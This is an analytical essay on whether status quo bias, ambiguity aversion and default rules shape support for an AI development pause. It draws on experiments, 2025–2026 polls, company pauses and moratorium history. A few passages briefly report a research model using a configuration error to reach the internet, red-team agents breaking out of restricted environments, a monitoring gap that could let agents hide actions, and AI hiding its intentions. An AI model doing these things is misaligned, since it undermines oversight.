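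A student first made 15 choices between a gamble that paid $10 or $4 and various other gambles, such as one that paid $9 or $6. Then she received the $10-or-$4 gamble and made the same choices again, this time by keeping or exchanging it. The bag with known odds held 50 white and 50 black chips. For the bag with unknown odds, the researchers set the number of white chips using the decimals of a stock market index at the time of payment, so they could not have rigged it, and students had no reason to change their guesses about it halfway through.

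The table shows how much more often students chose the $10-or-$4 gamble once they owned it. It also shows where we would expect a pull from loss aversion and from the unanimity rule, under which people leave the status quo only for an option that is better on every estimate.

| Odds of the gamble they owned | Odds of the alternative | Rise in choosing the owned gamble | Loss aversion | Unanimity rule |
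|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Known | 4 points (not statistically clear) | Pull | No pull |
| Known | Unknown | 12 points | Pull | Pull |
| Unknown | Known | 10 points | Pull | Pull |
| Unknown | Unknown | 1 point (not statistically clear) | Pull | Pull, probably the strongest |

The 10-point estimate is close to the 9 and 12 points that Roca and colleagues found when students received an unknown gamble and played for real money. Each of those two results was unclear on its own, but three similar estimates from different experiments are more convincing than any one of them.

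Loss aversion fits the results in only two of the four rows. Suppose a student owns the $10-or-$4 gamble and could exchange it for one that pays $8 or $6 from another bag. At even odds, exchanging is equally likely to leave her $4 better off, $2 better off, $2 worse off or $4 worse off than keeping it. If losses count double, the exchange scores (4 + 2 − 4 − 8) ÷ 4 = −1.5, and she refuses it. This calculation doesn't depend on whether the odds are known, so the pull should have appeared in every row. Maltz and Romagnoli checked that the choices they offered were fine-grained enough to detect it, assuming that losses weigh about 2.2 times as much as gains. If losses weigh only slightly more than gains, as Yechiam and Zeif's re-analysis suggests, the missing pull in two rows is unsurprising, but the pull of 10 and 12 points in the others becomes hard to explain.

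The unanimity rule fits three rows but not the last. Suppose a student thinks an unknown bag could hold anywhere from 30 to 70 white chips out of 100. The $10-or-$4 gamble is then worth between $5.80 and $8.20 to her. If she owns it, she should exchange it for a gamble with known odds only if that gamble is worth more than $8.20. A gamble on another unknown bag would have to be worth more than $8.20 even at its lowest estimate, which is a harder condition to meet. Using Ortoleva's version of the theory, Maltz and Romagnoli show that a student who keeps a known gamble because of this rule should also keep an unknown one when the alternative is unknown too. In the experiment, the pull of the status quo was smallest in that case.

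The evidence against both theories is moderate at best. The pull was clear in two groups and unclear in two others, but that does not prove that the groups differ. On average, ownership moved about 1.1 of the 15 decisions towards the owned gamble when only one option had unknown odds, and about 0.3 when the options were alike. By a rough calculation from the published figures, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in thirty. The pattern is worth taking seriously, but the experiment needs repeating with more students before anyone relies on the result.

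Maltz and Romagnoli suggest that people fall back on the status quo when the options are too dissimilar to compare easily. They point to earlier evidence that people show no such bias when they swap one sum of money for another, but ask for more money to give up a gamble than they would pay to get it. The safety budget does not fit this idea well, because Xiao and colleagues found their strongest bias there even though its four splits were very similar and all had uncertain effects. Perhaps people felt that they knew more about the existing split than about the others.

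### One uncertain option or two

If the pattern holds for AI, status quo bias should be strongest among people who see only one of the two options, a pause or continued development, as uncertain. One person may think a six-month halt is simple and well understood, but see the consequences of superintelligence as unknown. Another may expect AI to keep improving much as it has, but have no idea what an international ban would lead to. Each would tend to favour whichever option she regards as the status quo, which could be a pause or continued development.

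A person who sees both options as uncertain would have less of this bias and would have to choose on other grounds. Under the unanimity rule, the same person would be the most reluctant to leave the status quo. The two views therefore differ most on people who take the uncertainty on both sides seriously.

The unanimity rule also implies a larger pull than Maltz and Romagnoli found. They estimate that students would give up a gamble they owned only for an alternative worth about 5% to 6% more. If continuing is the status quo, the unanimity rule has the adviser from the earlier example switch to a pause only if it is worth at least 98. With a 5% pull on her midpoint value of 79, she would switch at about 83, so the pull would change her choice only when the two options were close in value.

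People could also learn that an option is less certain than they thought. Suppose someone regards continued development as the status quo and thinks only its outcome is uncertain. If he then reads about ways a pause might fail, he may like the pause less because he dislikes unknown odds. But his attachment to the status quo may also weaken, because the two options now look more alike. These experiments don't show which effect would be larger.

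If the status quo pulls people because the options are dissimilar, that pull would not weaken when the odds of both options are unknown. A pause is a set of rules and continued development is a technology that keeps changing, so the two would still be very different. Researchers could separate the two explanations by offering people a choice between two dissimilar options that are both uncertain, but Maltz and Romagnoli left such tests for later.

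Maltz and Romagnoli's experiment is also very different from the decision about AI. Every gamble paid at least $2, and the 5% to 6% they found amounts to about 40 cents. Nobody could lose money, let alone face a catastrophe, and other experiments have found that people mind unknown odds less when they stand to lose. Larger stakes might weaken the pull by making people compare the options more carefully, or strengthen it by making them more afraid of regretting a change.

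The gambles also stayed the same while the students thought about them. Ritov and Baron studied a status quo that changes unless somebody objects, but mostly with options whose outcomes were clear, such as library rules. None of these experiments combined a changing status quo with unknown odds, as a decision about AI does. Ritov and Baron found a reluctance to object, and Roca and colleagues found an attachment to an uncertain option. Together, these two effects could favour continued development. But if people see today's AI as the familiar option and future AI as the uncertain one, the effects would work against each other.

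## What do opinion polls about an AI pause show?

In 2025 and 2026 polls, most Americans thought AI was developing too fast, and between about half and two-thirds supported a pause, depending on how pollsters asked the question. It is harder to tell why they supported it, because the polls were not designed to separate bias from judgement. Experiments with chips and imaginary budgets show that people can be attached to an existing option or wary of unknown odds, but not whether either tendency shapes what the public wants done about AI.

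### The pace of development

In September 2026 the AP-NORC Center interviewed 2,140 US adults about AI. Of these, 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, 8% too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*), and 27% at about the right pace (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*). Democrats were more worried than Republicans, but 54% of Republicans chose "too quickly".

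These answers do not seem to depend much on the options offered. In Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), a February survey, people could also answer "not sure", and 16% did. Still, 63% said "too quickly", 19% said "about right" and 2% said "too slowly". In a May YouGov poll for The Economist, 71% said "too fast", according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026).

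Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may still not want it to stop. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported in September that Americans wanted AI to slow down but not stop. Supporters and opponents of a pause could both count these people on their side.

### Support for a pause

Few polls have asked about a pause itself. The London polling firm Public First surveyed more than 2,000 people in each of six countries for the news outlet Politico between 13 and 15 September 2026. It asked whether AI is already good enough that developers should pause to reduce the risks, or whether they should continue because more powerful models would bring large benefits. Depending on the country, 45.1% to 50.8% chose pausing and 30.6% to 39.8% chose continuing, according to the Ukrainian-language outlet IRTAFAX's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026).

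The Romanian outlet Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global* reported that support for a pause was highest in the United Kingdom and lowest in Germany. It also said that a majority of adults wanted a pause, but "about half" is more accurate. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reported that, of 2,064 adults in the United States, 48% chose the pause, 31% chose continuing and 22% did not know. People who had voted for Donald Trump in 2024 were almost evenly split, 44% to 40%, while voters on the left preferred a pause by 58% to 28%.

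The words "good enough" make today's AI the baseline. They also combine an opinion about today's AI with an opinion about a pause. A person may think that AI still has a lot to offer medicine but is too dangerous to develop further for now, so neither position quite fits her. Another may be content with today's AI but expect a pause to fail.

Verasight, a US polling firm, asked 1,509 adults a different question between 30 July and 4 August 2025. According to *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support*, the firm told them that some experts wanted a temporary pause, lasting until regulations were stronger, on building AI that does most tasks better than people. Of the respondents, 67% were in favour, 16% were opposed and 17% were not sure. More than half of the supporters were strongly in favour.

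The Future of Life Institute (2025), which organised the 2023 open letter, found that just under two-thirds of US adults supported an immediate pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe. In September 2026, Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reported similar support for the bill, which would ban superintelligence and pause other advanced development. Because the bill would do both, this result does not show how many people would back the pause alone.

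Polls published later in the autumn were mostly about the dangers of AI. The closest to the question of a pause was one that Mousicos (2026) described on 30 October in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, in which more than half of US voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. A voter could hold that view and still want companies to improve their present systems for years.

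### How the wording changes the answer

In 2023, YouGov asked about a pause on some kinds of AI development using three different wordings. Support was 58%, 61% and 60%, so the wording made almost no difference. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, then asked a more neutral question, because people may agree with a proposal when they sense that the questioner expects them to. It found 25% opposed and 51% in support, seven to ten points below YouGov's figures, although some of the gap could come from differences between the samples.

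| Poll | What people considered | For a pause | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 2023, three versions | A pause on some kinds of AI development | 58% to 61% | 19% to 23% |
| Rethink Priorities, 2023 | A similar pause, in more neutral words | 51% | 25% |
| Verasight, 2025 | A temporary pause that some experts had proposed | 67% | 16% |
| Public First, United States, 2026 | A pause because AI is good enough, or continuing for its benefits | 48% | 31% |

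The largest difference in the table is between Verasight's 67% and Public First's 48% a year later. The way the questions were asked is a better explanation than a fall in concern about AI, since the share of Americans who felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life was 50% in June 2025 and 52% in June 2026 (Pew Research Center, 2026). Public First gave people a reason to continue, and Verasight did not. Verasight also mentioned experts only on the side of the pause and called the pause temporary. Opposition to a pause was almost twice as high in Public First's poll, while the undecided share was only slightly higher.

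People also tend to support each cautious proposal when they consider it separately. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, and about 64% accepted an immediate pause. These figures add up to well over 100%, so many people seem to have approved of both. They may see the two as stages of one policy, or they may want anything stricter than the current arrangement. Either way, those who accepted a pause would not necessarily choose it over a slowdown.

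A question can also make caution seem to have no downside. Balara (2025), in *Fox News Poll*, reports that eight in ten registered voters preferred a careful approach to AI, while two in ten preferred rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. Few people would say they oppose being careful. When Public First asked more directly about the tradeoff, almost half of Trump's voters said the United States should not fall behind in AI even if keeping its lead meant taking risks. In several of the six countries, however, most people were willing to see their own country fall behind if that made AI safer.

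The order of questions may matter too. *AI Safety Toplines* (2025), by the advocacy group Demand Progress, shows that 76% of 2,000 US adults wanted the law to make companies prove their systems safe before releasing them. In the published results, that question follows one on whether AI could soon help to build weapons or blackmail users. If respondents answered in that order, they had just been asked about these dangers. A company could also meet the safety requirement without pausing, by training more capable models and keeping them private until it had proof.

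### Danger, jobs and distrust

The simplest explanation for supporting a pause is that people think AI is dangerous. In the US part of Public First's poll, 17% said that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. If everyone who saw at least a significant risk chose the pause, they would account for 37 of the 48 percentage points of support for it. These people need not be biased, because with the values in the earlier example, an adviser who is neutral towards ambiguity also recommends a pause whenever she puts the chance of catastrophe above 30%.

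Differences between voters support this explanation. Among voters on the left, 72% saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 61% of Trump's voters. This 11-point gap is close to the 14-point gap in support for a pause. But at least 15% of Americans saw a moderate risk or worse and still did not choose the pause, perhaps because they doubted that it would work or disliked its downsides.

It is also unclear how seriously people mean their answers about extinction. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters, 27% of whom thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. Only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. Perhaps many of those who expect extinction think it is far off, or that voting will not prevent it. Others may have had no settled view and picked a worried answer because it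 seemed appropriate. As in the experiments with vague odds, some may also have treated an unfamiliar danger as more likely than they would on reflection. If so, ambiguity has already affected their estimates of the danger, and a pollster cannot fully separate the two explanations by asking how dangerous AI is.

More Americans worry that AI will eliminate jobs than that it will cause human extinction. An October 2026 poll for ABC News and The Washington Post found that 65% saw a high risk of AI eliminating many jobs, while 33% saw a high risk of human extinction (The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*). The Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans who expect fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64% in August 2024 to 71% in June 2026. A pause would appeal to some of these people because it would stop AI from taking over more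 kinds of work, though companies could still replace workers with existing systems.

Loss aversion may strengthen this worry, since a job is something people already have. But a worker who expects to lose her income and has no assurance of another job is not making a mistake by opposing the change. In The Economist's poll, about three-quarters of those who were very worried about job losses were pessimistic about AI's effects on society, compared with about a third of those who were not worried. These figures don't directly measure support for a pause, and someone worried about her job might prefer retraining or a tax on automation.

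Distrust could raise or lower support for a pause. In February 2026, 58% of Americans had little or no trust in AI, according to YouGov (2026). In a Reuters/Ipsos poll cited in NDTV's *Could AI Development Finally Slow Down After Blue Sweep?* (2026), 73% thought technology companies had done too little to prevent harm to society. People who distrust the companies have a reason to want a pause. But governments would have to enforce it, and Americans do not trust them much on AI either. In the AP-NORC poll, 67% disapproved of how Trump was handling AI and 39% trusted neither party to do a good job. Someone who distrusts both the companies and the government might support a pause in principle but oppose any specific proposal.

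The drop in support when the question is more balanced suggests that some people agree with whatever a pollster proposes. But in a survey published by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), 49.5% of Americans rejected the statement that creating AI would be wrong whatever its benefits, and 46.2% rejected the view that humanity should not have the power to create it. In the same survey, 35.6% agreed that, given the potential benefits, it would be irresponsible not to create AI. They were willing to blame inaction, which omission bias would make people reluctant to do. These statements were about AI in general, and someone who is glad that chatbots exist may still oppose building superintelligence.

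### Status quo bias and ambiguity aversion

Only 19% of Americans in Pew's survey and 27% in AP-NORC's said that the pace of AI development is about right, which suggests that Americans are not strongly attached to the present pace. A minority do accept it as normal. One woman in New Mexico told the Associated Press that she expected AI to keep progressing and that its speed did not really bother her.

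Attachment to today's AI fits the answers better. In the ABC News poll, 50% of Americans said AI was good for them personally, although 57% said it was bad for society. People in other countries are more positive. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that positive feelings about AI outnumbered negative ones in 34 of the 37 countries Gallup surveyed. We would expect people who like the AI they have and fear what comes next to choose "good enough". But someone without status quo bias could hold the same view if she thinks the next systems will bring more danger than benefit.

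People may also use their expectations as a baseline. In March 2026, 51% of Americans said that AI was developing faster than they had expected, 38% said about as fast and 8% said more slowly (Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). For the 51%, a slowdown could feel like a return to the pace they had expected. In late 2026, Aktuálně.cz's *Skoro třetina lidí očekává, že se AI obrátí proti lidstvu* reported a Czech survey of 512 people in which only 7% expected no fundamental change from today, and 15% expected AI development to be greatly restricted or stopped. If their expectations are their baseline, even a pause would be a departure for most of these respondents.

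The laboratory results give a rough idea of how much status quo bias could matter. Among Americans who chose a side in Public First's poll, 48 out of 79, or about 61%, preferred the pause. Suppose the words "good enough" made all of them see a pause as the status quo, and that the pull was as strong as in Samuelson and Zeckhauser's formula. If *n* is the share who would prefer a pause with no status quo, then

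0.17 + 0.83*n* = 0.61,

which makes *n* about 53%. If they instead saw continued development as the status quo, the formula becomes 0.83*n* = 0.61 and *n* is about 73%. A pause would have the lead in both cases. Among Trump's voters, about 52% of those who chose a side preferred the pause, and the same steps give 43% and 63%. For them, the answer to which option is more popular could depend on the baseline. The formula comes from students making imaginary decisions, so these figures show only the size of effect to look for.

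Ambiguity aversion is harder to find in the polls, because none of these pollsters measured it. It cannot explain much of the support among the 17% who say that AI will almost certainly destroy humanity, since they do not regard the odds as unknown. It could matter more for people who call the risk moderate or cannot say how large it is. If those people supported a pause much more than others who confidently put the risk at a similar level, that would be evidence of ambiguity aversion. To test this, pollsters would need to ask people both how large they think the risk is and how sure they are.

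### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have asked people to choose between an AI pause and continued development while randomly varying which option is described as the status quo. Without such a study, nobody can say how much of the support for a pause, or the opposition to it, comes from status quo bias. The experiment would be fairly cheap to run.

Researchers would give everyone the same description of a two-year halt to training more capable models and of continued development. They would then randomly assign people to three groups. One group would read that a halt would keep AI as it is now, another would read that continuing would keep present policy as it is now, and the third would read neither sentence. Both sentences are true, so the researchers would not have to deceive anyone.

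If 60% of those with a view favoured a pause in the neutral group, the laboratory formula predicts about 67% support when pausing is the status quo and 50% when continuing is. About 130 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large at the usual standard of statistical significance. Detecting a five-point difference would take about 1,500 people per group, or 4,500 across the three groups, more than twice as many as Public First questioned in the United States.

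The neutral group would also show which baseline people use when nobody suggests one. If 66% of that group supported a pause, close to the figure for those who read that a halt keeps AI as it is, most people probably think of today's AI as the status quo. Support near 50% would suggest that they treat present policy as the status quo.

As with the safety budget, some people might infer from the label that there were good reasons for the policy already in place. To test this, the researchers could tell half of each group that the existing arrangement came about without anyone deciding on it. If the effect disappeared in that half, the inference would explain it.

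Changing the default outcome would separately test the reluctance to act. Some people would read that development continues unless Congress votes to stop it, and others that it stops on a fixed date unless Congress votes to extend it. Researchers would combine each version with each label to separate the two effects.

To test for ambiguity aversion, researchers could ask one group to suppose that all experts put the chance of catastrophe from continued development at 10%, and another to suppose that half of the experts put it at 1% and half at 19%, which gives the same average. More support for a pause in the second group would suggest a dislike of unclear odds. The researchers should also vary how much experts agree on the chance that a pause would hold, because uncertainty about the pause could cancel or reverse the effect. Some people might not believe the figures, so the researchers would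 also have to ask what chances each person had in mind when answering.

Finally, researchers could ask half of the sample whether they support a pause and the other half whether they support continuing. If 60% said yes to the pause and 55% said yes to continuing, the total of 115% would mean that at least some people agree with whichever proposal they see. Asking everyone about danger, jobs and trust before assigning the versions would show whether the labels moved people with firm opinions or mainly those who had hardly thought about the question. Those earlier questions also remind people of the dangers, so a small group should skip them.

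## What happens if nobody decides?

Polls and experiments measure what people would choose, but a society can also fail to choose. Legislators may disagree or the evidence may be unclear, and until they decide, existing rules determine whether AI development continues or pauses. Deadlock therefore favors whichever option those rules make the default.

In the US Senate, most bills need 60 of 100 votes to end debate. Suppose 55 senators want a pause. If no pause is in force, they fall short and development continues. If a pause is already law, it stays, because the 45 senators who would repeal it also fall short. Whenever 41 to 59 senators support a pause, the existing law stays in place, even if no senator has any status quo bias.

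### Who has to prove what

A rule can also set the default by assigning the burden of proof. Under a proceed-by-default rule, work continues until someone shows that it is harmful, while a halt-by-default rule stops work until someone shows that it is safe.

The adviser from the earlier example has estimates of the chance of catastrophe that run from 0.02 to 0.40, and continuing is better only below 0.30. Because her estimates fall on both sides of that threshold, she would have to continue under a proceed-by-default rule and stop under a halt-by-default one. The default rule determines her choice, just as the status quo does under the unanimity rule. The choice of default matters only while the evidence is unsettled, but with AI that could be a long time.

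The rules also affect who looks for evidence. If work proceeds by default, a regulator has to find evidence about systems the company controls, and the company has little reason to look hard for dangers. If work halts by default, the company has to do the research, but opponents of the technology can prolong the halt by raising doubts that nobody can quickly resolve.

In several industries where failures can kill, developers meet this burden with a safety case. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extends the idea to development, so that companies would have to explain why a system is safe enough to build as well as to release. "Safe enough" there means that the system does not pose an unacceptable risk, so somebody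 still has to decide how much risk is acceptable. In the adviser's example the limit is 0.30. If a law set it at 0.01, her highest estimate would have to fall from 0.40 to below 0.01, and the halt would probably last much longer.

OpenAI uses a halt-by-default rule on a small scale. When its monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they cannot, the company expects them to pause the activity, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). A mistaken pause does little harm because staff can restart the job after checking it, but mistakenly halting a whole industry would do far more.

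### How strong are defaults?

Most research on defaults concerns personal choices. In the best-known case, organ donation, the percentage of people who are donors is in the high nineties in countries where they must opt out, and far lower where they must sign up. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 datasets, covering 73,675 people, that each compared opt-out and opt-in versions of a choice. Opt-out defaults raised uptake by 0.68 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83), or about 27 percentage points where the choice was a simple yes or no.

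This is more than the 17-point gap between an existing option and an alternative in Samuelson and Zeckhauser's formula. One reason may be that leaving a default takes effort, whereas participants in their experiments only had to tick a different answer. The comparison is rough, though, because the two figures come from different kinds of decision.

Results also varied widely around the average. The default clearly raised uptake in 46 datasets, had no clear effect in ten and lowered it in two. Chance explains only about 2% of the variation between results. Defaults worked better for consumer choices than for environmental ones, and better when people saw the default as a recommendation or as something they already had. Researchers sometimes leave disappointing results unpublished, which would make the average too high. Jachimowicz and colleagues checked for this and found that, if anything,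 studies with large effects were missing, though they warned that such checks are unreliable when results vary this much.

Decision time may explain some of the variation. In *The Limits of Defaults*, White et al. (2021) ran four experiments, one with a nationally representative sample, and found that defaults had more influence on people who decided quickly. When people took longer, the default had little or no advantage. The result held when the researchers added four pilot experiments.

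A collective default differs from these in several ways. An employee can leave a pension plan by filling in a form, but a citizen cannot leave a national AI pause on her own. Politicians and campaigners have also had years to think about AI, and White et al.'s result suggests that the default should therefore have less psychological effect on them. But 55 senators still cannot pass a bill that needs 60 votes, however long they have thought about it. On the other hand, companies and campaign groups can spend years trying to change a law, while nobody lobbies over one employee's pension form. The 27-point figure is therefore a poor guide to how a default would affect an AI pause. The finding about recommendations may apply better, since citizens could take an existing law as a sign that experts approve of it.

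### Where the rules stand

Anthropic has moved from one kind of rule towards the other. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, dates from September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. From October 2024 the company also had to make a positive case that its models were well short of the dangerous thresholds, so unclear evidence counted against going ahead.

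Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February and dropped the pledge. The company argues that overall risk depends on every developer. If one paused while others continued, it says, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), from July, commits the company to delay in two situations. Both concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace its research staff or double the pace of AI progress:

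- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
- There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. Anthropic will then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good.

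Neither commitment applies if the evidence about competitors is unclear, and Anthropic expects to lack the information in many cases, so uncertainty about rivals now favours continuing. The company says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too, and Anthropic (2026) described an April revision as making clear that it remains free to do so. But it has not committed to pausing in those situations, and none of the four revisions between April and July restored the pledge.

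The change caused an argument about what the pledge had meant. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Effective Altruism Forum post by the person who led the rewrite, defends the change but accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to the pledge. A reader of the same post on LessWrong replied that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments. Whoever is right, a default that a company sets for itself is easy to change. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

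OpenAI's policy is closer to halt-by-default for the most dangerous capabilities. On 7 August 2026 the company said that Astra, a model still in development, might have reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required it to slow work on Astra until adequate safeguards were in place. Suspicion alone triggered the slowdown, since OpenAI did not conclude that Astra had crossed the threshold until 1 September. But OpenAI itself judges both how dangerous its models are and whether the safeguards are adequate.

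In September OpenAI also said that developers should have to make a safety case before frontier training runs continue. That would make halting by default an industry-wide rule, but it is only a proposal, like the similar one in its leaders' November essay.

Governments mostly let work proceed. Companies take part voluntarily in the US government's review of new models, and officials had not published the details by August, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The White House accord of September 2026 is also voluntary. The European Union's AI Act is binding, and it requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies its processes for doing this to models the company has released and, in some cases, to models it uses internally. The Act also lets the European Commission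 restrict, withdraw or recall general-purpose models on the EU market, but the Commission has to use that power before anything stops.

### The pauses of 2026

During 2026, both companies held back some of their own work.

| Pause | What stopped | Who decided on the restart | When work restarted |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning (training by reward) on its latest models for release, and its largest planned run | OpenAI | After two weeks for the models; 28 August for the largest run |
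| OpenAI, September | Training of its most capable models | OpenAI | 1 October |
| Anthropic, autumn | Initial training of its next model | Anthropic | After a delay of at least six weeks |

OpenAI gave two reasons for its summer pause, the attack on Hugging Face and the early evidence about Astra. It first stopped its frontier models from running code or using internet-connected tools in its research systems. It then checked each workload, and many stayed off until they met a new security standard. Safety research had priority in the move to the more secure systems. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) noted that smaller training runs and work on customer products continued. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), some small experimental runs were still on hold on 1 September. Staff had to justify each restart, but they did so to their own company, against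 a standard the company had written.

OpenAI's September pause came after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. Before restarting, OpenAI set teams of AI agents to break out of their restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). On 22 October, three weeks after training resumed, the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this. OpenAI had evidently not made the evaluators' approval a condition for restarting.

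Anthropic's delay has a minimum length but no stated end. Under its policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide on development plans. If the company relies heavily on the argument that competitors pose similar risks anyway, the board and the trust must also approve the risk assessment.

### Would a moratorium end?

OpenAI's pauses ended within weeks, but a government moratorium might not. Matthew Barnett made the case in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, his contribution to the 2023 debate. He put the chance that society would hold back advanced AI by more than ten years, through legal restrictions with no fixed end, at between 10% and 50%. He gave several reasons why a temporary moratorium would tend to continue:

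- **Proof.** An AI system might hide its intentions even under close examination. If companies had to prove that a system was safe, Barnett doubted that they could do it within decades.
- **Overhang.** The longer the halt, the larger the sudden jump in AI when it ended, and the more frightening it would be to allow it.
- **Other interests.** People who wanted to protect jobs, or simply to keep things as they were, could take over a moratorium that others had started for safety.

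Barnett's main example is Germany, which announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear power after the Fukushima accident in 2011. The moratorium became part of a policy of closing every plant, and the last reactors shut in 2023. Inertia explains only some of this, because the German parliament had already legislated a phase-out in 2002 and voted for a new one in June 2011. The moratorium may still have made parliament's decision easier, since the plants that closed under it never reopened.

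Other moratoria ended quickly. Barnett himself lists the 1974 halt to research on recombinant DNA, which researchers replaced with safety guidelines, and the 2014 moratorium on experiments that make viruses more dangerous. His examples show that a moratorium can end quickly or last, but not how often each happens. The proof argument also depends on how strict the standard is, since a safety case needs only to show that the risk is acceptable. One reader replied that experts could approve specific kinds of AI while others stayed restricted, so the halt would not have to end all at once.

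There is also strong pressure to resume. Barnett argued that any country that broke a global ban could become enormously rich, and that only something like a world government could maintain one for decades. Computing costs have halved roughly every two to three years, so even if a ban raised chip prices elevenfold, computing would return to its original cost in seven to ten years. President Trump's refusal of a slowdown and China's suspicion of American proposals are further signs of this pressure. These arguments are compatible with the first set, because a moratorium could remain law in one country while developers elsewhere ignored it.

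How long a halt lasts depends largely on who can end it. OpenAI reported that the summer's security measures caused great cost and delays to its research, so it had reason to resume quickly. An official who lifts a government moratorium risks blame if disaster follows, but few people would blame her for keeping it in place if that delayed a cure by five years. The company pauses of 2026 are therefore weak evidence that a government's moratorium would be short.

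### Expiry dates and reviews

Legislators could write an end date into a moratorium, but inertia would then favor letting it expire. The Senate example shows this. The table assumes that changing the default takes 60 votes, except under the last rule, where senators must vote on a fixed date and a simple majority decides.

| Rule | 55 senators want a pause | 45 senators want a pause |
|---|---|---|
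| No pause unless 60 vote to start one | No pause | No pause |
| Pause stays unless 60 vote to repeal it | Pause | Pause |
| Pause expires unless 60 vote to renew it | No pause | No pause |
| Required vote on a fixed date, simple majority | Pause | No pause |

The outcome depends on what most senators want only under the last rule. For individuals, the nearest equivalent is a form on which they must tick yes or no, with neither box ticked in advance.

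A fixed review also has weaknesses. The date may arrive before the evidence does, and the senators would then have to vote under much the same uncertainty as before. They could reduce this problem by agreeing in advance on what evidence would justify restarting, just as the adviser could write down her limit of 0.30. Companies could also buy chips during a pause and start very large training runs the day it ended. A review could limit this jump by raising the permitted size of training runs in steps and requiring evidence for each increase, much as OpenAI restarted its workloads one at a time.

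Regular reviews can also apply to a company that never paused development. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months and must explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. Outside reviewers may comment on the report, but the company makes the final decision. To give the review the force of the required Senate vote, a regulator would have to give someone outside the company a say in whether work continues.

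## Is planning for the worst case reasonable, and does it mean a pause?

Senators reviewing a moratorium need a way to decide when the evidence is inconclusive. They could follow the maxmin rule and plan for the worst estimate they cannot rule out. Decision theorists disagree about whether this is rational. Anyone who accepts the rule must still work out whether it favors a pause, since pausing and continuing development can both go badly.

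### An urn with three colours

Leonard Savage, the statistician who proposed the regret rule, also laid the foundation for the standard theory of rational choice. One of his axioms is the sure-thing principle. If two options have the same result in some circumstance, that circumstance should not affect the choice between them.

A second urn problem in Ellsberg's 1961 paper tests this principle. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red. The other 60 are black or yellow, in unknown proportion. A player draws one ball and wins $100 if her ticket covers its colour.

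| Ticket | Winning colours | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| A | Red | 1/3 |
| B | Black | 0 to 2/3 |
| C | Red or yellow | 1/3 to 1 |
| D | Black or yellow | 2/3 |

Many people prefer A to B and D to C, as does anyone who follows the maxmin rule. But C and D are the same bets as A and B, except that a yellow ball also pays, and it pays the same amount in both. Under the sure-thing principle, a person who prefers A to B should therefore also prefer C to D.

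Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, argue against treating such choices as rational, because doing so leads to behaviour most economists would call absurd. For example, suppose a player in the urn game already wins on yellow and may add either red or black. If she decides before the draw, she adds black, which gives her ticket D and a known two-thirds chance of winning.

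Now suppose an assistant draws the ball first and tells her whether it is yellow. If it is not, she has to choose between red and black. If the urn has *b* black balls, the chance of red is now 30 ÷ (30 + *b*), which is at least 1/3. The chance of black is *b* ÷ (30 + *b*), which could be 0. She picks red under the maxmin rule. She had planned to pick black, but she changed her choice after learning that the ball was not yellow, even though she knew in advance that she might learn this.

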